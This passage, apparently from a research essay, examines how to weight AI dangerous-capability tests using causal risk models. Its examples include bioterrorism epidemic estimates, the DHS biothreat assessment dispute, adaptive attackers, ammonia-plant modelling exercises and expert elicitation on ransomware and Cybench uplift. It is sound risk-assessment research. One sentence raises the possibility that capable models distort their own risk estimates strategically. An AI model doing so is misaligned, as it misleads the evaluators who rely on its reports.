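Averaging the slopes gives the expected rise in loss from a small improvement. But the model with the steepest slope can dominate that average, so skilled work would stay in first place until the evaluators were 92% sure that the substitute existed. Averaging the shares looks more balanced but doesn't correspond to any expected loss. Either average also depends on which models the team built. If every model counted equally, four slightly different versions of the original model would together count four times as much as one model with the substitute.

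Reporting a range avoids this false agreement. Skilled work's share would range from 12% to 88%, which is too wide to support a single score but shows that the structure is worth investigating. Evaluators can also report a range for a whole AI system. The system in the earlier example, which raises the three probabilities to 0.75, 0.06 and 0.3, adds 115 units a year in the original model and about 27 in the model with the substitute. If a developer would add safeguards above 20 units, it would add them under either model, so the dispute doesn't affect that decision. If the limit were 50 units, the developer would add them only under the original model.

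Evaluators still have to judge which models to include in the range. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) ranks the capabilities that governments and others need for responding to AI crises. It chooses scenarios for their variety rather than their likelihood, because nobody knows the probabilities well. Choosing models the same way would keep evaluators from testing their weights only against near-copies of one model. But the range would have no natural limit, since someone can always add a stranger scenario, and the paper warns that including scenarios without careful selection can introduce bias.

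A more cautious option is to keep only the comparisons on which all the models agree. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as a good sign. In the example, only the ranking of delivery above planning survives, because the models disagree about skilled work and not about these two steps. When every attack needs both delivery and planning, the ratio of their slopes depends only on their own probabilities, whatever happens at skilled work. Evaluators can look for such comparisons before they settle the rest of the structure.

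Suites X and Y can't be ranked this way, but Suite X adds at least 8 units in both models, while Suite Y adds anything from 0.2 to 10. An evaluator could therefore safely give X a substantial weight, but would need to know more about skilled work before doing the same for Y.

Agreement is weak evidence if the models share a blind spot. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios assume a human attacker, so a ranking that held in every one could still fail for an AI system acting on its own. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the order of Shapley values stays the same when the experts' estimates change. This is a useful check on the numbers, but it keeps the gates and pathways fixed. They caution that a stable order doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

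Experiments on parts of a model could do more to settle its structure. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the model's estimates with results from controlled trials, such as those that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. A trial that requires participants to use a prescribed method for skilled work can correct the probability of that step but can't reveal a substitute for it. Letting participants reach the same goal in any way they like allows the organisers to see which routes they try and whether the step that looked hardest was necessary.

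## Whether fixed weights hold when capabilities interact and people respond

A causal risk model with the right steps and gates can still produce weights that stop applying when several factors change at once. An AI system may give people more than one new ability, more people may attempt an attack because it looks feasible, and attackers and defenders may react to each other. A slope leaves out these combined changes because it describes the effect of changing one factor while everything else stays fixed.

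### A model of one biological threat

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker, or a group of at most five people, deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- laboratory success, the share of them who could do the technical work under good conditions
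- operational success, the share of those who would also manage it in the real world without anyone stopping them
- willingness, the share who would try in a given year
- escalation, the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti does this separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and everyone else, then adds the results.

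In the first of two AI scenarios, an AI system has passed two tests. It raised the share of science graduates who completed a demanding laboratory project by ten percentage points in a controlled trial, and an expert panel rated the attack plans that graduates wrote with its help as satisfactory. The second scenario adds help with finding a more dangerous pathogen. Both describe the risk before any new safeguards.

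| | Baseline | Laboratory and planning help | Pathogen help as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success (doctorates / graduates / others) | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Willingness per million (same order) | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| **Annual probability of an epidemic** | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) |
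| **Expected deaths a year** | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

The ranges cover 90% of Righetti's simulations, and the central results are medians. Expected loss is an average, which is higher than the median when the upper values are so far above it. If the uncertainty were lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the average would be about four times the median in all three columns, so the ratios between the scenarios would hardly change.

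Laboratory and planning help adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, a figure US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, this comes to about $100 billion. Righetti considers that enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Under this scenario, the number of people capable of the attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people don't have a doctorate in biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one are much less willing to try. Measuring risk by the number of capable people would therefore overstate the increase.

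Planning help should raise operational success, but the people who become capable only with AI are probably less able, on average, than those who are capable today. Righetti assumes that these two effects cancel out and leaves operational success unchanged. An evaluator who derived weights only from the parameters that changed would therefore give planning help no weight, even though the estimated risk would be lower without it.

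### Two changes at once

Righetti also changes laboratory success and willingness for science graduates alone, with everything else at the baseline.

| Change for science graduates | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | about 2,000 |
| Laboratory success rises to 10% | under 10,000 |
| Willingness rises to 1 per million | under 33,000 |
| Both | over 100,000 |

No fixed pair of weights can reproduce these results. Weights that match the separate changes must attribute fewer than 8,000 added deaths to the rise in laboratory success and fewer than 31,000 to the rise in willingness. A weighted sum would then predict fewer than 41,000 deaths for both changes together, less than half the model's figure. Weights large enough to match the combined result would overstate the effect of at least one of the separate changes.

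The deaths caused by science graduates are proportional to laboratory success multiplied by willingness. One more percentage point of laboratory success adds 33 times as many deaths when willingness is 1 per million as when it is 0.03 per million. The correct weight for a laboratory test therefore depends on willingness, which no test of an AI system measures. Taking logarithms would turn the multiplication into a sum for science graduates, but not for total deaths, because the deaths caused by the other two groups are added to theirs.

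The same interaction also affects the AI scenarios. Righetti doubles willingness among science graduates and others, because more people might try if they knew that AI had made success much more likely. For science graduates, laboratory success rises elevenfold and willingness twofold, so the deaths they cause rise 22-fold. The rise in laboratory success alone would add 10 times the baseline number of deaths, and the rise in willingness alone would add 1 times that number, but together they add 21 times. If the AI system's laboratory help causes the rise in willingness, a test of that help should get about twice as much weight as it would if willingness were fixed.

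The doubling is a judgement, and Righetti rates the public evidence on willingness as low. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if given the chance. If few would, willingness may stay near the baseline even as AI systems improve, and the highest estimates would not apply.

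The time an attack takes also matters, because many attackers give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months but only 8% for a year. An AI system that shortened the work from a year to three months would therefore quadruple the share who keep going long enough to finish. A test that gives everyone the same deadline and records only who succeeds could miss much of this effect.

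The weight of pathogen help also depends on what else attackers can do. Once they have laboratory and planning help, pathogen help multiplies expected deaths by about 3.7, from 14,000 to 52,000, adding 38,000. At the baseline, the same multiplier would add only about 5,400, so the weight is seven times as large when attackers have the other help. This fits Righetti's interviews with experts, many of whom said that no single hard step blocks every attempt. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where removing several layers does more than removing each one separately.

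### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, estimated each parameter themselves and saw the result calculated from their estimates. They could then give a different final answer if they thought the model left something out. Several did, but the model mostly approximated their final views well.

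With laboratory and planning help, the reviewers' median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had seen those first, which may have influenced them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen the estimates. Righetti finds that larger group's answers broadly consistent with the model's result for the scenario with pathogen help.

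Two sets of estimates can have similar totals but imply different weights. The six experts' median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 at baseline to 7,000 with laboratory and planning help, and to 68,000 when pathogen help was added. Pathogen help therefore accounts for 97% of the increase, compared with 76% in Righetti's estimates. The difference may not mean much, since each of the experts' figures is the median of six very uncertain answers. But an evaluator who divided a testing budget in proportion to these shares would spend 3% on laboratory and planning help using the experts' figures and 24% using Righetti's.

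Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people, a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

Righetti gives escalation the same value for all three groups, so uncertainty about it doesn't affect the relative weights of laboratory help and willingness. But the median expert and median superforecaster both thought escalation differs between the groups. If less trained attackers also have a lower chance of causing an epidemic, helping them adds less risk than the model estimates, and tests of that help deserve less weight.

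### Probabilities for attackers' choices

Righetti's model takes willingness as an input, although it results from people's decisions. A similar practice in US biodefence started a dispute in the 2000s. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. According to an interim review by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, the assessment used a 17-step event tree for each agent. Experts assigned probabilities to attackers' decisions, such as the choice of target, just as they did to chance events.

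In its final review in 2008, the National Research Council objected that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Unlike storms, terrorists watch what defenders do and adjust their plans. The committee advised DHS not to use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected this and other problems. It also wanted DHS to remove repeated attacks from the model, because all the assumptions and values would change after a first attack. Task weights from a model of yearly losses might likewise no longer apply after the first successful attack.

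Five members of the committee gave a simpler version of the argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center and another to their using planes. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

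Multiplying small probabilities doesn't make the total too low if the model includes all the plans. If an attacker will choose one of 100 equally likely plans, each plan has a probability of 1%, but the probability of an attack is still 100%. Multiplying does make every plan look minor, though, and it is inaccurate if the attacker has a strong reason to prefer one of them.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) accepted most of the committee's conclusions but disputed several key recommendations, including the advice not to use the assessment. It said intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities. It also cited a simpler parallel analysis that confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend entirely on the event trees, but DHS produced both analyses, so they may have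 shared mistakes.

The dispute continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) proposed expected consequences as a useful first measure, calculated by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the consequences. They saw no fundamental difference between probabilities for terrorism and for natural hazards, since both summarise what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Gerald Brown had served on the committee that reviewed it.

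Ezell and colleagues have a good case about total risk, because an expert can consider what terrorists want and express the conclusion as a probability. But a weight describes what happens when something changes, such as the difficulty of a step, and attackers may then choose differently. If analysts keep the old probability, their weights can be wrong even when their estimate of the present risk is right.

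Brown and Cox also doubt that the experts' probabilities are reliable. They cite a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict political and military decisions slightly worse than chance. Righetti is more optimistic and cites a 2017 paper by Tetlock and others on the promise of forecasting where there are few past cases. Neither the book nor the paper tests predictions of how attackers respond to a new AI system.

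### What attackers know

Brown and Cox's main example has one attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends heavy protection against it.

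Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and uses A if it wouldn't. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection against both saves 576,000. The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, even though both plans are as difficult as before. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from Brown and Cox's numbers.

| What the attacker can check in advance | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
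|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans, using A if both would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The weights also depend on whether the attacker can check in advance if a plan would work. If the attacker can't check either plan, making A slightly easier adds no risk, because the attacker always chooses B. If the attacker can check B, each extra percentage point of success for A adds 0.4 points to the overall chance, because B would fail 40% of the time and the attacker would then switch to A. The two plans then work like an OR gate, since the attack fails only if both would fail.

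An AI system could therefore increase the risk without making either plan easier. If it only helped the attacker find out whether B would work, it would raise the overall chance of success from 60% to 72%. A model with fixed choices would give this ability no weight, because the ability doesn't change any success rate in the model.

By Brown and Cox's numbers, an attacker who can research both plans would kill 720,000 people on average if there were no protection, compared with 600,000 if the attacker could research neither. An attacker who can research both gives up 28% of the time, but all the remaining attacks succeed. Brown and Cox say that the risk is lowest in this case because the attacker sometimes gives up, but their numbers don't support that conclusion.

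Brown and Cox also show that publishing a risk ranking can make it wrong. Suppose experts publish a ranking of five attacks by likelihood. An attacker might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker then uses the middle one, which the ranking treats as less likely than the top two. If an attacker instead always chose the plan ranked most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would turn out to be right. Published task weights could similarly become wrong if attackers used them to find pathways that evaluators rarely test.

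Past success rates can mislead as well. In another invented example, highly trained attackers succeeded in 50% of type A attacks and 91% of type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type B was easier for both groups, but its overall success rate was only 11%, compared with 46% for type A, because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the type B attacks. If better defences against type A pushed attackers towards type B, both groups would succeed about twice as often. The example doesn't explain why trained attackers chose type A a thousand times and type B only eleven times. If opportunities for type B were rare, few attackers could switch.

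A baseline success rate taken from incident records may be high because only skilled groups attempt the step. An AI system that brought in beginners would lower the average even if it helped everyone. Attack frequency and success rate can also depend on each other. An attacker who waits for a good opportunity attacks less often but succeeds more often, so an analyst can't always change one factor and hold the other fixed.

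### Attackers who switch pathways

Substitution can move the risk to a pathway whose steps have no weight. In the three-step example, ten attempts a year with a success rate of 1 in 500 cause an expected loss of 20 units. Suppose an alternative pathway has a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same harm per success. Attackers know both rates and choose the higher one, so all ten attempts use the original pathway and every step on the alternative has a weight of zero.

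Suppose defenders reduce the probability of delivery from 0.2 to 0.05. The original pathway then succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. If the attackers kept using it, the expected loss would fall to 5 units a year, but they do better by switching to the alternative, so the loss is 10 units. All the weight should therefore move from tests for planning, skilled work and delivery to the steps of the alternative, though evaluators may have no tests for those steps. If only half of the attackers switched, the loss would be 7.5 units, and both pathways would have some weight.

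An AI system can cause the same kind of switch. With the original defences, if a system raised the alternative pathway's success rate to 3 in 1,000, all ten attempts would move to that pathway and the expected loss would rise from 20 to 30 units. The weighted sum would predict no increase, because every weight on that pathway was zero.

Switching can also reduce the harm that an AI system adds. Righetti thinks that many potential attackers don't spend long on biological weapons because easier options exist, such as conventional explosives. If AI led some of them to try a biological attack instead, the added harm would be the expected harm of the new attack minus that of the one they gave up. The harm subtracted is probably comparatively small when the new attack is a rare one that could kill millions, but it could cancel most of the increase when someone switches from one kind of fraud to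 another.

### When defences improve

Better defence lowers a task's weight even if attackers don't switch. The Birnbaum importance of skilled work is 1,000 when delivery succeeds with probability 0.2. If defenders halve that probability, the importance falls to 500, because only half as many of the attackers who complete the skilled work go on to cause harm. A task that tests skilled work should then count for half as many units of loss, even though neither the AI system nor the task has changed.

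Sometimes the same system helps both sides. Suppose an AI system raises the probability of skilled work from 0.02 to 0.03 and also helps defenders reduce delivery from 0.2 to 0.12. The weighted sum adds 10 units for the first effect and subtracts 8 for the second, so the system appears to add 2 units of loss. The actual loss falls by 2 units:

Expected loss = 10 × (0.5 × 0.03 × 0.12) × 1,000 = 18 units a year

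The fixed weights give the wrong sign because better defence also stops some of the extra attackers who get past the skilled-work step. But if attackers gained the system's help a year before defenders used it, the loss that year would be 30 units.

### Models in which attackers choose

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's final review, describes three ways to include people's choices in the model.

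The simplest approach keeps much of the DHS event tree but has the attacker choose the option with the greatest expected damage at each decision. Analysts could build it with standard software. However, task weights can change abruptly under this rule, because only the chosen option gets any weight, and a small change in the estimates can shift all of that weight to another option.

A more elaborate model has three stages. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is available. In symbols, the defender looks for

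min over d of max over a of min over m of [ D(d, a) − R(d, a, m) ]

where d is the defence, a the attack, m the response afterwards, D the expected damage before that response, and R the damage that the response prevents. Budgets limit both sides. The third model uses game theory and treats the damage from each pair of choices as uncertain. The committee didn't yet know how long this model would take to run on a problem of realistic size.

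These models need fewer guesses about what attackers will choose but more assumptions about what they want and know. The committee's versions assume roughly that attackers want to maximise whatever defenders want to minimise. The chapter cites a captured al-Qaeda manual as support and argues that defenders will do better than the model predicts if attackers have other aims. Even if the total loss is lower than predicted, the weights could be wrong, because attackers with other aims may use different pathways.

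DHS objected that such attackers know too much. Even the US government, after years of modeling, can't always predict the damage from a biological attack, so a terrorist group is unlikely to know early on which choices will lead to the worst outcome. DHS argued that the models should use the damage attackers expect, but it had no data on this. It planned to study these approaches and continued to estimate the likelihood and impact of such attacks. In 2011, DHS supplied estimates for a national risk assessment, but they are secret, so outsiders can't check how far its methods had changed.

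The two-pathway example shows how much the extra assumptions matter. Suppose all ten attempts would cause a loss of 20 units on the original pathway or 10 on the alternative if nobody defended against them. Defenders can stop a share of the attempts on each pathway, but the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. Their best defence stops two-thirds of attempts on the original pathway and one-third on the alternative, which leaves a loss of 6.7 units whichever pathway attackers choose. An AI system then adds one unit to the undefended loss on one of the pathways.

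| Behaviour | Rise in loss if AI helps on the original pathway | Rise in loss if AI helps on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stay on the original pathway and defences stay fixed | 0.33 | 0 |
| Attackers switch to the better pathway and defences stay fixed | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Attackers switch and defenders adjust | 0.11 | 0.43 |

If attackers never switch, only help on the original pathway matters. If they do switch, help on the alternative adds twice as much loss, because fewer defences protect it. If defenders also adjust, it adds four times as much. The last row assumes defenders notice the change and move resources before attackers act. That may be realistic for software filters but not for vaccines or new buildings.

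Evaluators who don't know which row applies could follow Brown and Cox, who recommend limiting the worst loss across everything an attacker might know. If they took the highest figure in each column, the alternative pathway would get twice the weight of the original. Some of the tests might then cover a pathway that nobody uses. Protecting lightly against both plans has a similar drawback.

This still works only for pathways that someone has thought of. The National Academies suggest red-team exercises, in which people play the attackers and try to win with limited resources and information. These can reveal options that the analysts missed, but the National Academies caution that the exercises don't directly show how to divide a budget among defences. Evaluators would have to add any new pathway to the model and recalculate the weights.

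## Whether independent modellers reach the same weights

Two teams with the same information about a pathway can build different models of it. If their weights also differ, the weights depend partly on the team as well as on the risk. Safety researchers have tested how much the team matters by having several teams analyse the same industrial installation.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a series of these tests for nuclear plants in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four exercises, on system reliability, failures with a common cause, human error, and the sequence of events in an accident. Ten teams took part in the exercise on common-cause failures and analysed a backup water supply at the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).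 Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

In the exercise on systems reliability, each team gave a range for its own estimate, but these ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) cite this result in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, their report on ASSURANCE, a later exercise of the same kind. The same problem could affect weights published with error bars, because a team's error bars reflect its uncertainty about the numbers in its own model and don't cover how far another team's model would differ.

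### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams analysed a plant that stores ammonia and receives it by ship, truck and pipeline. They had the same documents, visited the site once and could question the staff. Each team looked for hazards in its own way, then estimated how often accidents would happen and how far the gas would spread. All seven also analysed a common set of accidents. Six teams used probabilities, and the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail.

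All the teams found the most important accidents, but their frequency estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, the estimates ranged from once in 50 million years to once in 2,500 years. Much of the disagreement came from how the teams defined the accident rather than how often they thought pipes break. They had assumed anything from 10 to 900 metres of pipe, and they disagreed about how many hours a year it was in use. When they repeated the calculation with the same length and hours, the highest estimate was less than six times the lowest.

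Shared assumptions didn't always help. For a failure of the arm that unloads trucks, the highest revised estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had split this failure into four causes but could find failure data for only one, so its result depended mostly on guesses about the other three. For the rupture of a truck's tank, the gap grew from about 150-fold to 3,100-fold because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

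Lauridsen and colleagues could measure only the part of the spread that came from input values. Measuring the effect of structure would have required putting the same inputs into every model, which was impossible because the models contained different events. The truck arm shows that structure can matter a great deal, but its share of the overall spread is unknown.

They also report that the six probabilistic teams agreed well on which accidents were most and least likely. For a closer check, the table uses the revised frequencies to show each accident's share of the combined frequency, for the accidents that each team estimated. If every accident did the same harm, this share would be the accident's Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of present risk that involves it.

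| Team | Combined frequency | Ship unloading arm | Truck unloading arm | Second most frequent accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 years | 95% | 0.5% | Break in a four-inch pipe |
| 2 | 1 in 2,100 years | 99% | 0.03% | Break in a four-inch pipe |
| 3 | 1 in 100 years | 78% | 21% | Truck unloading arm |
| 4 | 1 in 200 years | 99.8% | 0.05% | Truck unloading arm |
| 5 | 1 in 12,000 years | 63% | 7% | Rupture of a pressurised tank |
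| 7 | 1 in 37,000 years | 48% | 2% | Rupture of a ship's tank |

The combined frequencies differ almost 400-fold, but all six teams put the ship unloading arm first, and its share of the total varies only about twofold. The teams put four different accidents second, and the truck arm's share varies nearly 700-fold, more than the totals do. The exercise therefore supports the claim that independent teams can find the main source of risk, but not that they would give similar weights to anything else. The agreement on first place also depended partly on common assumptions, since only four of the six teams had put the ship arm first before adopting them.

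Team 6, which counted barriers, reached nearly the opposite ranking. It placed the ship arm accident among the least likely, because the arm had four barriers, and the truck arm accident among the most likely, because that arm had only one. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers does not account for how strong each one is.

The teams also disagreed about harm. For the rupture of a ship's tank, one team estimated that the ammonia could still kill 1% of people at 65 metres, while two others put that distance at 10,000 metres. This kind of accident was poorly understood, and the teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% of the ammonia would evaporate from the water. Weights based on expected loss would combine this disagreement with the one about frequency.

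### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI's ransomware model allows a narrower comparison, because the nine human experts and five experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated values for the same structure. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated estimates for the probabilities of attack steps were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to multiply the total risk by a much larger factor, in some cases over ten times as large.

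Differences in a few quantities are enough to produce a gap of that size. Lowering two quantities by 70% each reduces the total by 91%, while lowering seven probabilities by 6% each reduces it by only 35%.

An error in the estimated number of attackers doesn't change the attack steps' weights relative to one another, but their weights relative to quantities such as the number of attackers can change considerably. Suppose human experts think AI will raise the number of attackers from 100 to 400, simulated experts think it will raise it to 120, and both expect the success rate to rise from 2% to 3%. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers accounts for 77% of the combined increase using the human experts' estimates and 31% using the simulated experts'. Evaluators using the human experts' estimates would therefore focus mainly on abilities that bring in new attackers, such as guiding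 a beginner, while those using the simulated experts' estimates would focus mainly on abilities that help an attack succeed.

The agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a weight depends on how much a probability changes, not on its level. If the baseline is 50%, a human estimate of 56% and a simulated estimate of 53% differ by only about 5%, but the human estimate implies twice the uplift and so twice the weight.

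Some answers would produce implausible weights. One human expert gave the same estimate for a factor however hard the tasks an AI system could solve, which would give the benchmark no weight for that factor. The simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, which would make the weight negative over part of the scale. This makes no sense when the system can also solve all the easier tasks. They may have based their estimates on how closely each task resembled the attack step, or the difficulty ranking may have been wrong. Human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

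Evaluators can't easily fix this by trusting the most confident experts. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, but the human experts differed greatly in whether they did so. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

The simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were versions of one language model and so were not independent. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. More capable models might also distort their estimates strategically. Human experts avoid that problem, but few know both AI and the relevant field of attack well.

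### The Cybench pilot

An earlier pilot suggests that groups of human experts can also reach different weights. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about developing and deploying malware, one step of an attack on a large company. The baseline probability of success was 25%. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated what the probability would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve.

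Estimates of the probability at this step ranged from 30% to 35% with the AI systems of the time and from 40% to 65% with a system that could solve all of Cybench. The uplift over the baseline from solving every task is therefore between 15 and 40 percentage points. Cybench's weight at this step would differ by a factor of 2.7 depending on which end of that range is right, even though everyone used the same step, baseline and tasks.

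Much of the difference was between two groups that discussed the tasks separately. Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use such a system well. The groups disagreed about what a test score means, so more precise scores would not resolve the disagreement.

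Discussion brought the estimates within a group closer together. One member of Group B first gave 75% for the easiest task and then changed it to 30%, near the others' answers. On the fourth task, the estimates of three members of Group A went from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%. If evaluators had invited only one of the groups, they might have mistaken its consensus for evidence that the weight was reliable.

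The pilot was too small to show how common such splits are. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Each task took 15 minutes, and some participants felt pressure to raise their answers as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues conclude that adding more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend tests that resemble the real step more closely, such as comparisons of people working with and without AI.

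Neither SaferAI study let the experts choose the steps. When analysts choose their own, similar arithmetic can lead to opposite conclusions, as two studies of nuclear terrorism show. In 2006, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, published a model in which one plausible set of values gave a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. In the 2009 book *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome. With a 50% chance at each, only about one attempt in a million would succeed, so even a hundred attempts would leave a risk of about one in 10,000. Equal chances also give every barrier 5% of the Birnbaum weight, so the weights depend only on the length of the list and can't be used to identify the hardest barrier.

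### Checking weights before a catastrophe

Even if independent teams agreed on the weights, they could all be wrong. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened and that the models exist to help prevent them. Evaluators can still check parts of a model, though those with the largest weights are often the hardest to check.

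A controlled trial can measure how much an AI system helps with one step. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 in each group. In the three-step example, the rise from 50% to 60% would add 4 units of loss at planning, and the rise from 2% to 3% would add 10 at skilled work, so the more important effect requires a trial about ten times as large. The laboratory trial that Musheno describes had 153 participants in total.

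Investigators can use near misses to test a model long before any attempt fully succeeds. The original three-step model predicts that one attempt every ten years will get past skilled work, and that a fifth of those will also get through delivery. If the model were right, the chance of seeing at least five attempts get past skilled work in ten years would be about 0.4%. If investigators did find five, multiplying by the 0.2 probability of delivery would give an estimate of one success every ten years instead of every 50. This count would also be evidence that the error lies before delivery, and breaking the attempts down by stage could locate it.

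Nuclear engineers call such events precursors. In 1982, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the NRC used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which was 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The comparison partly depends on the accident at Three Mile Island, which was among the precursors, because one accident in a few hundred reactor-years is enough to produce a rate of about the size estimated in 1982. Precursors can still reveal more about weights than a count of accidents, because each one shows which defences failed and which held.

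AI risk has no comparable record. Near misses are poorly documented, and software vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI helped someone exploit a vulnerability. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a model against past losses. Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline to become harder to observe as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. Eventually, measuring how people perform without AI may require recruiting participants for a trial.

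Smaller harms happen more often, so modellers can use them to test the steps they share with a catastrophe. Records of ransomware attacks on small companies, for example, could show whether AI helps criminals get into networks. They would provide little evidence about coordinating attacks on dozens of power facilities, which GovAI considers the main obstacle to a catastrophic blackout. Criminals also change their methods, which complicates these checks. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Clop ransomware group, which used to encrypt and steal data but increasingly only steals it.

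Participants in the 2026 workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues proposed recording every assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. Modellers could then use threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI systems to find assumptions that no longer hold. The participants generally preferred to update a model when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates. They also wanted an independent body to collect sensitive reports. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up when companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

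These proposals would improve individual models, but they don't test whether another team would reach the same weights. An exercise like ASSURANCE could test this by giving several teams the same documents about one type of attack and having each build its own model and calculate weights for the same set of tests. The teams would then repeat the work with common definitions to see how much disagreement remained. Jackson and colleagues warn that models with different structures are hard to compare, and the ammonia teams could not put the same inputs into all of their models. Task weights avoid part of this problem because teams that divide an attack into completely different steps can still compare how much expected loss each assigns to a higher score on the same test.
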